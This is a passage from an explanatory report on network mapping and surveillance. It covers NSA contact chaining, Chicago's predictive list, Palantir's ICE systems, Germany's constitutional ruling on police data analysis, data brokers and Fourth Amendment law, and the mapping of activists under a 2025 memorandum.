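The US National Security Agency (NSA) used chaining on a huge database of Americans' call records. Its analysts could go three steps from a number they suspected of links to terrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calculated in January 2014 that if everyone had 75 contacts, one search could bring in the records of more than 420,000 numbers. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism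 investigation. President Obama cut the limit to two steps that month, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board's finding about effectiveness concerns a database of almost everybody's calls, so it is weaker evidence about a detective who starts with a courier and orders records one person at a time.

### Where following links has worked

Some of the best evidence for link analysis comes from cases in which investigators followed money. Welcome to Video was a website that sold videos of child sexual abuse for bitcoin. Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, but without names. US tax investigators sent small payments to the site and watched the money move to an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had the details of the account holder, Jong Woo Son, a young man in South Korea. The investigators then worked backwards from the site's payment addresses to its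 customers, many of whom had bought their bitcoin from exchanges that knew who they were. In October 2019 the US Justice Department announced that police had arrested 337 of the site's users around the world and rescued at least 23 children whom users were abusing.

A New York trafficking case gives weaker evidence than the Welcome to Video case, in which links led to hundreds of suspects whom police could not otherwise have named. The Manhattan district attorney's office used Memex, a set of search tools funded by the Pentagon's research agency, to connect online sex adverts that shared details such as a phone number. Prosecutors credited it with helping to convict Benjamin Gaston, whom a judge sentenced to at least 50 years in prison in 2014. But they were judging a tool they used themselves, and a woman who had escaped could also tell police what happened.

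Each of those links was also part of the crime, because the payment bought the video. A phone call to a courier is much weaker evidence. Neither case shows how many innocent people investigators looked at, a number police forces rarely publish.

### Chicago's list

In 2013, the Chicago Police Department tried to predict violence from links between people. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology gave it the Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people their model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting or homicide. A person scored highly if people arrested with him, or people arrested with those people, had later been killed. Gun violence does cluster in small social circles, so the idea had some basis. Police commanders received the names but little guidance on what to do with them.

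Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and published their results in 2016. They compared people on the list with similar people not on it, and checked whether citywide homicides departed from their earlier trend.

People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting than the comparison group, and the list did not change the city's homicide trend. But they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list, which was meant to prevent violence, to find suspects after shootings. The comparison can't fully rule out that people on the list committed more shootings, since matching only accounts for differences that appear in the data.

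Of 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the pilot began, three were on the list. Those three were 0.7 per cent of the people listed, whereas about 0.015 per cent of the city's roughly 2.7 million residents were killed. People on the list were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, so the model had found people at high risk, though three deaths is a small number to calculate from. But the list did not include the other 402 victims, and more than 99 per cent of the people on it were not killed that year.

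The department said it had improved the model since RAND evaluated an early version. It also extended the scores far beyond the original list, and data it later released covered nearly 400,000 people. The department dropped the programme in November 2019. In January 2020 Chicago's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable, that officers had not had enough training to use them, and that the department had too few controls on who could see them.

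### What Palantir has built for ICE

Palantir, whose software the Pearl team borrowed, is now the main supplier of such tools to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its Gotham platform breaks down records from an agency's separate systems into people, vehicles, addresses and events, and links them in one searchable network. Nicole Bennett's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (Techdirt, 2025) gives the example of mapping a suspected gang member's network from arrest logs and licence-plate readers. Police can also search for people by details as small as a tattoo. Bennett reports that work that used to take weeks now takes hours.

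ICE has run its case files on Gotham since 2014, according to heise's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system*. Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that deals with crimes such as drug smuggling, is the main user of the system, which is called Investigative Case Management (ICM). The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC, 2026), a Quaker group that campaigns against ICM, says the system combines records including immigration and employment history, location data, financial activity, number plates, and data on family relationships bought from data brokers.

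In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir about $30 million to build an extension called ImmigrationOS for Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch that carries out deportations. According to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, ICE justified not inviting other bidders by arguing that it urgently needed to target violent groups such as MS-13 and that only Palantir, which already ran ICM, could deliver without unacceptable delays. AFSC says the system also identifies people who have overstayed a visa, which is normally a civil matter, not a crime.

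ICE has continued to rely on Palantir. In September 2025 it renewed the software licences and support for ImmigrationOS, again naming Palantir as the only possible source (ExecutiveGov, 2025). A notice on Sweetspot, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) Investigative Case Management (ICM)*, shows that ICE planned to modernise ICM the same way, with responses due in January 2026. In October 2026 it cancelled a competition for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system to Foundry, another Palantir platform (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*). The official justification gave no price or schedule. Problems that a 2022 audit had found in the visa records were still unresolved and will carry over to the new platform. Bennett estimates ICE's total spending on Palantir at more than $200 million, while Ahmed (2026), in *‘Domestic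 Terrorism’: ICE Contractor Palantir’s Tools for Tracking Dissent*, counted obligations of more than $139 million.

### A map that starts from a place

Palantir's newest tool for ICE is an app called ELITE. It maps possible deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each, and gives a confidence score for the person's current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’: The Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid*, which drew on internal ICE material and testimony from an official. ICE uses the app to find places where many people it might detain could live. Some of the addresses come from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes (Fortune, 2026).

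The analyst in the cocaine case used contact chaining, starting with a suspect and looking for people he knew. An officer using ELITE can instead start with a neighbourhood and look up who lives there, and the search isn't limited to people whom ICE already had a reason to look for.

Suppose the app gives 100 addresses a score of 80 per cent and the score is perfectly accurate. Officers who visited all of them would go to 20 homes where the person they want doesn't live. The score also doesn't cover the other people in the building, whom officers may question anyway.

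Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that ELITE was standard on deportation officers' phones by September 2026. ICE had quickly hired more than 12,000 people, and some new officers could use the app before passing their background checks. "You can access it without full background clearance," one officer said. The government had not published the privacy assessment that the law requires for such a tool. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, replied to Loftus's questions.

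ICE is also adding records that people gave to the government or to companies for other reasons. In August 2026 it was preparing to feed LexisNexis data into a Palantir system, according to Cox (2026), *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*. ICE also gave Palantir voter data, which the company was getting ready to load into a tool it had built for ICE, according to documents described in Knutson (2026), *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*.

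### Which parts use AI

Much of this doesn't need AI. Joining a car to its registered owner, or listing everyone who has used an address, is an ordinary database search that police could run twenty years ago. AI matters more in a few specific jobs:

| Function | How much AI is involved |
|---|---|
| Joining case files, vehicles and phone records in ICM | Little; mostly matching on shared details |
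| Summarising tips from the public | A language model writes the summary |
| Scoring addresses in ELITE | Loftus describes the app as AI-driven, but ICE has not published how it works out the score |
| Choosing whom to arrest first in ImmigrationOS | ICE describes the aim, not the method |

DHS lists the tip summaries in the inventory of its AI uses that it published in January 2026. A poor summary could matter a lot, because if it omits that a tip came from an angry ex-husband, an officer who reads only the summary won't know. Nobody outside the agency and its contractor can check how much AI the two functions at the bottom of the table use, or how often it is wrong.

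### Access controls and logs

Palantir says that it sells software and does not collect or sell personal data. Its customers own their records and decide who may see them. They can limit an officer to certain files, or to certain fields within a file, and ask for a reason before a search. The software logs what each user does, so a supervisor can look up who searched for whom. A newsroom spreadsheet or a pile of paper files has none of these protections. DHS told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Palantir had been a contractor for 14 years, supporting case management and enforcement.

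Critics reply that the public can't check any of this. Bennett points out that Gotham is proprietary, so even elected officials can't see why it highlights one connection over another. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told Loftus that giving ELITE to staff before their vetting was finished allowed them to "access and potentially misuse data". The Inquirer reported that some Palantir staff have discussed ending the ImmigrationOS contract if ICE acts outside the law.

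The two sides are partly talking about different things. Logs are good for catching an officer who looks up a former girlfriend. Wired reported in 2023 that ICE had investigated staff and contractors hundreds of times since 2016 over suspected misuse of its databases, and logs presumably help to catch such cases. But when ICE itself decides to search Medicaid addresses, every officer who does so is following the rules, and the log will show no violation. Palantir's controls enforce whatever policy the agency sets, so somebody else has to limit the policy. Germany's highest court has tried to set such limits.

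### The German ruling

Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, and its police used their version, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Hamburg passed a law almost identical to Hesse's but had not used it. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against both laws (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

Germans have a constitutional right to informational self-determination, a say in who uses their personal data and for what. The court held that joining records the police already have interferes with this right for everyone whose data goes into the analysis, partly because the combination can reveal things that none of the records contained and can come close to a full profile of a person. The court did not ban the tools. It accepted the state governments' argument that police needed them because they now face far more data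 than officers can search by conventional means, especially when time is short.

Instead, it tied the depth of the analysis to the gravity of the danger. The more the software can reveal about people, the better the reason police need. How much it reveals depends on which data goes in and which methods the law allows, so lawmakers can choose where on the scale they want to be:

| What the law lets the software do | When police may use it |
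|---|---|
| Combine broad data with complex methods and reveal a lot about people | Only to protect something as weighty as life or liberty, and only when there is an identifiable danger to it |
| Use narrower data or simpler methods | To prevent crimes of considerable weight if there is an identifiable danger, or on weaker signs of danger if something weightier is at stake |
| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly, or look for dangerous places without producing information on people | It may be enough that the police keep to the rules on the purposes for which they collected the data |

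An identifiable danger exists, roughly, when known facts point to particular people causing a particular kind of harm, even if nobody knows when or where. A general worry about burglaries would not count.

The court struck down the part of each law that let police run the analysis as a precaution against future serious crimes. Both laws allowed almost any data, including records on people not suspected of anything, and almost any method, including self-learning systems and open searches for statistical anomalies. The court wrote that police could build profiles of people and their circles "with just one click". It didn't rule on another part, which covered averting existing dangers, because the complaints about it were inadmissible.

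Hesse's police used the tool more narrowly than their law required, only after a crime or suspected crime and when they expected similar ones to follow. The court said this was still not enough, because it didn't require an identifiable danger. It also judged the laws by everything they permitted, even though the software couldn't yet do all of it. This looks wise now, because language models have since made many of the missing searches possible.

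Hamburg's provision was void immediately. Hesse could keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under temporary rules. Those rules required officers to have specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and to expect similar crimes that would threaten lives or the security of the state. Officers had to explain this in writing each time, and they could not use data from phone tapping, undercover officers or similarly intrusive methods.

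The most debatable part of the ruling is in the bottom row of the table, which treats speed alone as fairly harmless if the police learn nothing they could not have learned by hand. But, as with the anonymous accounts, quick and easy searches let the police cover a whole movement instead of a few suspects.

### What lawmakers did next

Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a new legal basis for his state's own Palantir-based system, VeRA. Bavaria also asked the research organisation Fraunhofer to review the source code. A code review can show whether the software secretly sends data elsewhere, but the court objected to what the police may do with the software.

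Hesse and Hamburg rewrote their laws, and other states then passed their own. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, calls this a wave of legislation and notes that two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. The court had shown lawmakers in detail how to make the analysis less intrusive, mainly by leaving out certain data. Lawmakers have made little use of this guidance, according to Bergemann and Kinz (2026) in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that police merge the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search, and that the laws set no limit on how long police may keep it.

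The federal government has bills before the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that would give similar powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police. A companion bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would let investigators analyse data across separate criminal cases. The Bundestag first debated the package on 8 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). The powers were still only planned on 20 October, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

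*Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026), published by the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, reports on a hearing on 21 September at which eight experts testified. Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, called the powers up to date and welcomed wording that doesn't tie police to one technology. Alexander Poitz, a police union leader, said the draft allowed access to sensitive data only in specific cases and under set conditions. Almost everyone except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted the bills dropped. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor who trains public officials, said automated analysis was probably the most powerful instrument to come before lawmakers in 25 years.

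The main legal complaint is that the bills' thresholds are too low. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, makes this complaint and also criticises the bills for not requiring a judge's approval. GFF (2026), a civil-rights group that brings constitutional cases, adds that police could pass their data to private companies for AI training. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds no adequate answers on discrimination or on how someone could challenge a result in court. The threshold complaint is serious under the court's own reasoning, because a law that names broad data and leaves the method open belongs in the top row of the table and so needs the strictest conditions.

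### The EU's rules on predicting crime

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems in all member states from assessing or predicting a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or judging their personality traits. The law's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car as examples of what police may not rely on alone. The ban doesn't cover AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

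Contact chaining from a courier caught with cocaine therefore remains legal. Chicago's list would be much harder to defend, because being arrested alongside someone who was later killed is not a fact about any crime of one's own. A police force might argue that an officer made the final decision, so the prediction was not based "solely" on profiling, but an officer who simply works down a list adds very little judgment. The list also tried to predict who would be a victim, which the ban doesn't cover. The Act treats such predictions as high-risk, so police may use them if the system meets rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

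*Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026) explains that police analysis platforms also regularly count as high-risk. Even in Europe, an ICE-style app would probably fall outside the ban on crime prediction, because it estimates where people live, not whether they will offend.

The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. This matters for the German bills because they would let police search the web for a face. At the hearing, Link said that using an outside service such as PimEyes would spare the police from collecting the pictures themselves, which the Act forbids. Köver points out that these services break the same rule. According to both the Bundestag's research service and an opinion written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, such searches are impossible without a database of this kind.

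## What do data brokers add to the map?

If German police search for faces through PimEyes, they will be using pictures that a company collected. American agencies already buy many other kinds of personal data from data brokers. Under California law, a company is a data broker only if it has no direct relationship with the people whose information it sells, so most people have never dealt with the companies that sell their records.

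The maps described so far mostly show recorded relationships, such as a directorship or a phone call. Data brokers can add a person's movements, which reveal relationships that nobody recorded.

### How a broker builds a profile

Imagine a woman called Dana who owns a flat, drives a car and has a weather app on her phone. A broker can join at least four kinds of record about her:

| Source | What it adds | What ties it to Dana |
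|---|---|---|
| Public records, such as property deeds and court files | Her address, a divorce, an unpaid debt | Name and address |
| Credit-header data, the identifying lines at the top of a credit report | Birth date, phone numbers, past addresses | Social Security number |
| Vehicle registrations and licence-plate cameras | Where and when cameras photographed her car | Number plate |
| Phone apps and online adverts | Where her phone has been | Advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise a phone |

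The Social Security number in credit-header data keeps Dana's records linked even if she marries, changes her surname and moves. It also separates people who share a name, which TransUnion's alerts failed to do for Sergio Ramirez. Many immigrants can't get a Social Security number and pay tax under a separate taxpayer number. Joffe-Block (2026) reported for NPR in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* that ThunderCat Technology has a contract to supply data on those taxpayer numbers to Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that uses Palantir's case system.

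The phone is harder to link to a person because an advertising identifier has no name on it. But most phones are at their owner's home at night and at their owner's workplace during the working day. In 2009 the computer scientists Philippe Golle and Kurt Partridge calculated how many American workers share the same combination of home and workplace. When both locations were known to the census block, often a single city block, the median worker was the only person with that combination. With census tracts, which hold about 4,000 people each, the median worker was one of 21.

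A property record or credit header can then supply the name. Brokers use machine learning to make such connections, according to *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026), a presentation by two analysts at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group. The result is still a guess, because if Dana's sister lives with her and works at the same hospital, the pattern fits them both.

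Location data also produces links between people. An analyst could take Healy's table of colonists, replace the colonists with phones and the organisations with places and hours, such as a union hall on Tuesday at seven, and enter a 1 wherever a phone was present. The same multiplication then counts how often each pair of phones was in the same place at the same time, without any membership records. But the table may also include a man who waits for his bus outside the hall every Tuesday, and by the UNODC manual's standard every link it produces would be unconfirmed and drawn as a dotted line.

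### From a weather app to a government

When Dana opens her weather app, her location can leave the phone in two ways. The app may contain another company's code, which sends her location to that company. The app may also sell its advertising space in an automated auction. To attract bids, the auction sends Dana's advertising identifier, and often her location, to many companies at once. Companies that lose the auction still receive the data, and some keep it. Bowman and Dwyer say these auctions can broadcast a person's location thousands of times a day.

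A broker then buys the data, perhaps from a company that bought it from someone else, and combines it with data from other apps. Webloc is one product at the end of this chain. In *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes it as a system for monitoring hundreds of millions of people with data from consumer apps and digital advertising. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed Webloc, and its successor, Penlink, now sells it. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used it since at least 2022, and El Salvador's national police are also customers. The Hacker News (2026) lists ICE, the US military and the Texas Department of Public Safety among its American customers.

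In January 2026, 404 Media reported that a Webloc user can draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it and follow a phone to the other places it went. Someone who had never heard of Dana could draw a shape around the union hall, find Dana's phone and follow it home.

### The companies that serve both sides

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and the legal research service Westlaw, also sells an investigation service called CLEAR to law firms, companies and police. CLEAR draws on addresses, phone and utility records, vehicle registrations, licence plates, social media and location data, according to *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a letter that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 28 other groups sent to Senate committee leaders in August.

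The next month ICE gave the company's government arm a $125 million contract to monitor up to a million people, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*. ICE wants to identify possible crime and fraud before it happens, a kind of prediction that worked badly in Chicago. The defence contractor CACI ran a similar service for ICE from 2020 to 2025, with about $106 million committed to it. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, a DHS spokesperson declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods".

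LexisNexis has a similar range of products. Reporters use its Nexis service for news archives and public records, while police use Accurint. By 2021 the version of Accurint that ICE used could also search police records from more than 1,500 agencies. LexisNexis does not give reporters access to those records.

Both companies ask users to choose a permitted purpose from a list before they see certain records. The lists follow federal laws that restrict each kind of data:

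| Law | Records covered | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act | Driving-licence and vehicle-registration records | Government agencies, insurers, licensed private investigators and people involved in lawsuits, among others |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Data from financial companies, including credit headers | People with a listed purpose, such as preventing fraud, and police in some circumstances |
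| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit reports and similar files | Lenders, employers, landlords and others with a listed purpose |

None of these laws has a general exemption for journalism, so a licensed private detective can often see a fuller profile of a mayor than a reporter investigating the mayor can. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Chicago police officers sue the Sun-Times for publishing their heights, weights and other details from driving licence records. The newspaper had used these details to question whether police had rigged a line-up involving the nephew of the city's former mayor.

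The rules also depend heavily on the user's honesty. Companies vet their customers and can audit searches, but a user who selects "fraud prevention" as the purpose usually gets the record immediately. Thomson Reuters bars customers from using CLEAR to decide who gets a loan, a job or a home. It says CLEAR reports are not credit reports, so the legal duty of accuracy that TransUnion broke doesn't protect the people in them.

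### Do agencies need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. For decades the main exception for business records was the third-party doctrine, under which people lost constitutional protection for information they gave to a bank or phone company.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone-location records. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records from his phone company with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The court held that obtaining a week or more of such records was a search, because they gave a detailed picture of a person's life and hardly anyone can do without a phone.

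In June 2026 the court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit-union robbery had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the crime, and eventually received three users' names. The government argued that collecting data for such a short period wasn't a search. The court disagreed and held that the amount of data makes no difference. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) read the decision as a two-part test for data held by a company, based on how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it.

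Webloc's map search resembles the search in *Chatrie*, but the customer pays a company instead of applying to a judge. Agencies argue that they may buy what anyone else may buy, and that a broker sells its data willingly, whereas Carpenter's phone company had to hand over his records. They also note that courts have long let police use evidence that a private person found without police prompting. ICE adds that the location data it buys is tied to advertising identifiers, not phone numbers.

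The advertising-identifier argument is the weakest of these, since Golle and Partridge's figures show how little information is needed to identify the person behind a location trail. The claim that anyone may buy is only partly true. Private buyers can get raw location data, but Penlink sells its products mainly to police and other agencies, and few private citizens could afford them. In 2001 the Supreme Court treated a police heat scan of a house as a search partly because the public didn't generally use such scanners.

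The argument about willing sellers is harder to answer. Laperruque and Ringrose reply that Dana never really agreed to the sale, and that it makes little sense for her rights to depend on whether the government paid. The disagreement is about what the Fourth Amendment protects. If it protects people from the state learning certain things about them, buying the data is as bad as demanding it, but if it protects them from state compulsion, buying avoids the problem. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* tend to support the first reading, but both cases involved compelled disclosure. As Criminal Legal News notes in *Surveillance for Sale*, courts have not squarely decided whether the Fourth Amendment covers such purchases.

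A ruling on whether buying data is a search may be years away. Agencies rarely reveal that they bought data, so defendants seldom know there is anything to challenge. The *Chatrie* warrant dates from 2019, and a lower court still has to decide whether it was reasonable. Even if courts rule that buying data is a search, they would still have to decide in each case whether the search was reasonable, as Lawfare points out about *Chatrie*.

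### What Congress and regulators have done

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a warrant or other legal process to get. Courts could not admit evidence from illegal purchases, and agencies could not pass the data to one another. Senators and representatives from both parties first introduced it in 2021. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never did.

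In 2026 supporters tried to attach the ban to the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. One senator warned colleagues in April that they would not get another chance that year (Congressional Record, 2026). But on 11 June the House failed to pass even a short extension of Section 702 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). In late August, Joffe-Block reported that Congress had still not passed a ban on buying.

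Congress doesn't know how much data the agencies buy. In 2021 CDT found 30 public contracts worth about $86 million, which it believes were a very small part of the total. FBI Director Kash Patel told lawmakers in March 2026 that the Justice Department buys commercial data and uses it in investigations. Intelligence agencies have become somewhat more open. A 2022 review for the Director of National Intelligence found that they didn't know how much they were buying, and in September 2026 the director's office published its first report with statistics on their purchases. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argued in November that this has widened the gap in transparency between them and federal police agencies, and that Congress should make the police agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it.

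Federal regulators have acted against a few brokers. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, a supplier to government agencies, of selling sensitive location data without making sure people had consented. The settlement restricted such sales but made exceptions for national security and law enforcement. That month the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many brokers as credit-reporting companies, which would have limited sales of credit headers. It dropped the proposal in May 2025.

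California has gone further for its own residents, who since January 2026 have been able to use a system called DROP to send a single deletion request to all brokers registered with the state. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the data, or face fines of $200 a day for each request they ignore. The law exempts public records and data already covered by federal credit and bank-privacy laws, so Dana could get a broker to delete her phone's trail but probably not her property deed or credit header. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that customers have already downloaded.

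### The Maryland complaint

Maryland's privacy law, which legislators strengthened from July 2026, bars brokers from selling residents' location data to police who have no subpoena or warrant. It also bars them from selling personal data to immigration agencies unless the law requires it or the agency has a warrant. Greg Nojeim of CDT told Joffe-Block that an ICE subpoena, which the agency can issue without a judge, is not enough to get a Marylander's sensitive data. The law doesn't apply to government bodies, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office in *Data Privacy in Maryland*, so it can't stop ICE from trying to buy the data.

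In August 2026 the immigrant-rights group We Are CASA and 11 other organisations asked the attorney general to investigate several companies, including Penlink, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and the licence-plate camera company Flock Safety. They accuse the companies of selling location data, selling to ICE, or both. Thomson Reuters said it complied with all applicable laws, and it states on its website that its licence-plate product offers randomly collected images and can't track a car in real time. Penlink called the allegations false, said it did not illegally sell Marylanders' precise location data, and asked the groups to withdraw the complaint against it.

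Maryland counts a location as precise if the technology can place someone within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres), so a company could blur its data to just beyond that distance and argue that the restriction no longer applied. Each point would then cover about 0.9 square kilometres, which can be the size of a census tract in a city. On Golle and Partridge's figures, knowing Dana's home and workplace only that roughly would still narrow the candidates to around 21 people, and her number plate or a single social media post might then be enough to identify her.

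The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, declined to comment on the complaint. One of its lawyers, Abrams (2026), had told legislators in a February letter on *Senate Bill 504* that the office supported the aim of restricting such sales but had reservations about the legal mechanism. A bill in Congress, the SECURE Data Act, would replace state privacy laws with weaker protections, according to *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026), from the Maryland Attorney General's Office.

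### Buyers that a government ban would miss

In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that it had used commercially available app data to trace the phone of a priest who was then general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. The data didn't include names, but one phone's movements matched places where he lived and worked. That phone had sent signals from a gay dating app. He resigned just before the story appeared. The Pillar treated the story as accountability reporting on a senior official who had helped coordinate the bishops' response to sexual abuse. It had no evidence that he had contacted minors or broken any law.

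The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a Denver non-profit had spent at least $4 million on similar data to identify priests who used such apps, and had shared its findings with bishops. The group's president argued that the Church may use data because big companies do so all the time. The agencies likewise justify their purchases by saying that anyone may buy the data.

A warrant rule for government purchases would not have affected either buyer. It also would not stop Hungarian intelligence from tracking Americans' phones, if Webloc contains their data. Opponents can reasonably argue that a ban would leave American police with less information than a church group or a foreign intelligence service.

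Private buyers can't arrest or deport anyone, so there is good reason to hold the state to a stricter rule even when others can buy. Congress has already restricted some foreign buyers through a 2024 law that bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 adds limits on bulk sales, including sales of location data from more than 1,000 American devices. Neither measure lists Hungary or El Salvador as an adversary. Buyers can also hide behind shell companies, which the ownership maps that reporters build can help expose.

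The objection is therefore a better argument for also restricting sellers than for letting agencies buy freely. Maryland's law partly does this by barring brokers from collecting or sharing sensitive data unless a customer's requested service needs it or certain legal demands apply. Joffe-Block reports that New Jersey, Virginia, Oregon and Connecticut have also banned sales of some sensitive data. But restricting sellers alone would not be enough, because an agency could look for a broker in a state with no such law.

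Restricting sellers would make some journalism harder. In 2024 reporters at netzpolitik.org and the Bavarian broadcaster BR obtained a free sample of 3.6 billion location points from a broker and used it to show that anyone could follow people who worked at German military and intelligence sites. Under a strict ban on sales they might not have obtained the file, though there would also have been much less of this tracking to expose.

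## How has network mapping been turned on activists and journalists?

Anyone can usually map a political movement without a data broker, using free public sources such as activists' blogs, charities' accounts and governments' lists of grants. Jennica Pounds, an American software engineer who posts on X as DataRepublican, began by mapping federal grants in 2025. By the end of August 2026 she had a job at the Pentagon and had published a map of thousands of anarchist and anti-fascist blogs.

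### A search tool for federal grants

DOGE, the team that cancelled Halimi's contract, could not cancel a grant without its identification number. The numbers were public, but Pounds told Deseret News in March 2025 that there was no effective way to search for them. She built a site where a user could look up an organisation and see how much federal money it received. The site also covered donations to political committees, charity officers' salaries and connections between influential policymakers.

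Her stated aim was the same as a watchdog's. She said governments had long used technology to watch the public, and that AI now let ordinary citizens search public spending for waste and corruption. On 21 January 2025 she pointed DOGE to $229 million in grants to Global Refuge, a religious charity that helps immigrants. Elon Musk replied "Noted", and less than two weeks later he announced that DOGE was "rapidly shutting down" payments to the charity. Musk had seen her post, though DOGE might have found the grants anyway.

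Some of her claims relied on long chains of grants. She suggested that the commentator Bill Kristol, a critic of Trump, preferred "the deep state" because his advocacy group had received money from a non-profit, which had received money from another non-profit, which had received money from USAID, the US foreign aid agency. An invented example shows how little such a chain can mean:

- USAID provides a tenth of charity A's income.
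- A's grants provide a twentieth of charity B's income.
- B gives $100,000 to group C.

If every dollar mixes evenly with the rest, USAID's share of C's grant is 0.1 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $500. The true figure may be zero, because government grants usually fund a particular project and A can't pass the money on as it likes.

Pounds was anonymous until 26 February 2025, when Rolling Stone published her name. Strangers then left bad reviews of the distillery she owns with her husband, and the couple took their two sons out of school and stayed in Florida. Rolling Stone could fairly argue that the public should know who was influencing federal spending, but the distillery and the children had no part in that influence.

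### The order to trace funders

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025. On 25 September, President Trump signed a national security memorandum called *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (NSPM-7). It instructed the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal agents and local police, to investigate political violence as the work of organised networks. They were to investigate the people who commit the violence, the institutions and individuals who fund them, and the officers and employees of organisations that aid them.

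The Treasury was also to trace the money and guide banks on reporting suspicious transactions. The Internal Revenue Service was to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation financed political violence, directly or indirectly, and to refer offenders to the Justice Department. In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism.

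Investigators often follow money to people who order or pay for violence, and the memorandum lists real killings and attempted killings. But its description of the networks is a problem because it treats anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" as among the common threads in the violence. Millions of peaceful people hold some version of these views, so few of the people an investigator found by searching for them would be violent.

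The word "indirectly" adds to the problem. Aiding a crime usually requires knowledge and intent, and a grant record doesn't establish either. If a foundation gave $50,000 to a legal-aid charity and one of the charity's clients later burned a police car, a map would show the foundation two steps from the arsonist.

American law provides for lists of foreign terrorist organisations but has no formal list of domestic ones. On 13 November 2025 the State Department announced that it would designate four European groups: Antifa Ost in Germany, an Italian anarchist federation and two Greek groups. Manila Bulletin (2025) noted that some European leftist groups share an ideology, but that police seizures have generally not shown them sharing resources. The evidence that these groups formed a network was therefore thin, although there was stronger evidence that some were violent. The department later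 offered up to $10 million for information on the four groups' funding, according to The European Conservative's *Washington Targets Antifa Finances With $10 Million Bounty*. A reward that large gives private network mappers a reason to look for financial links.

### The sanctions on NoBlogs' host

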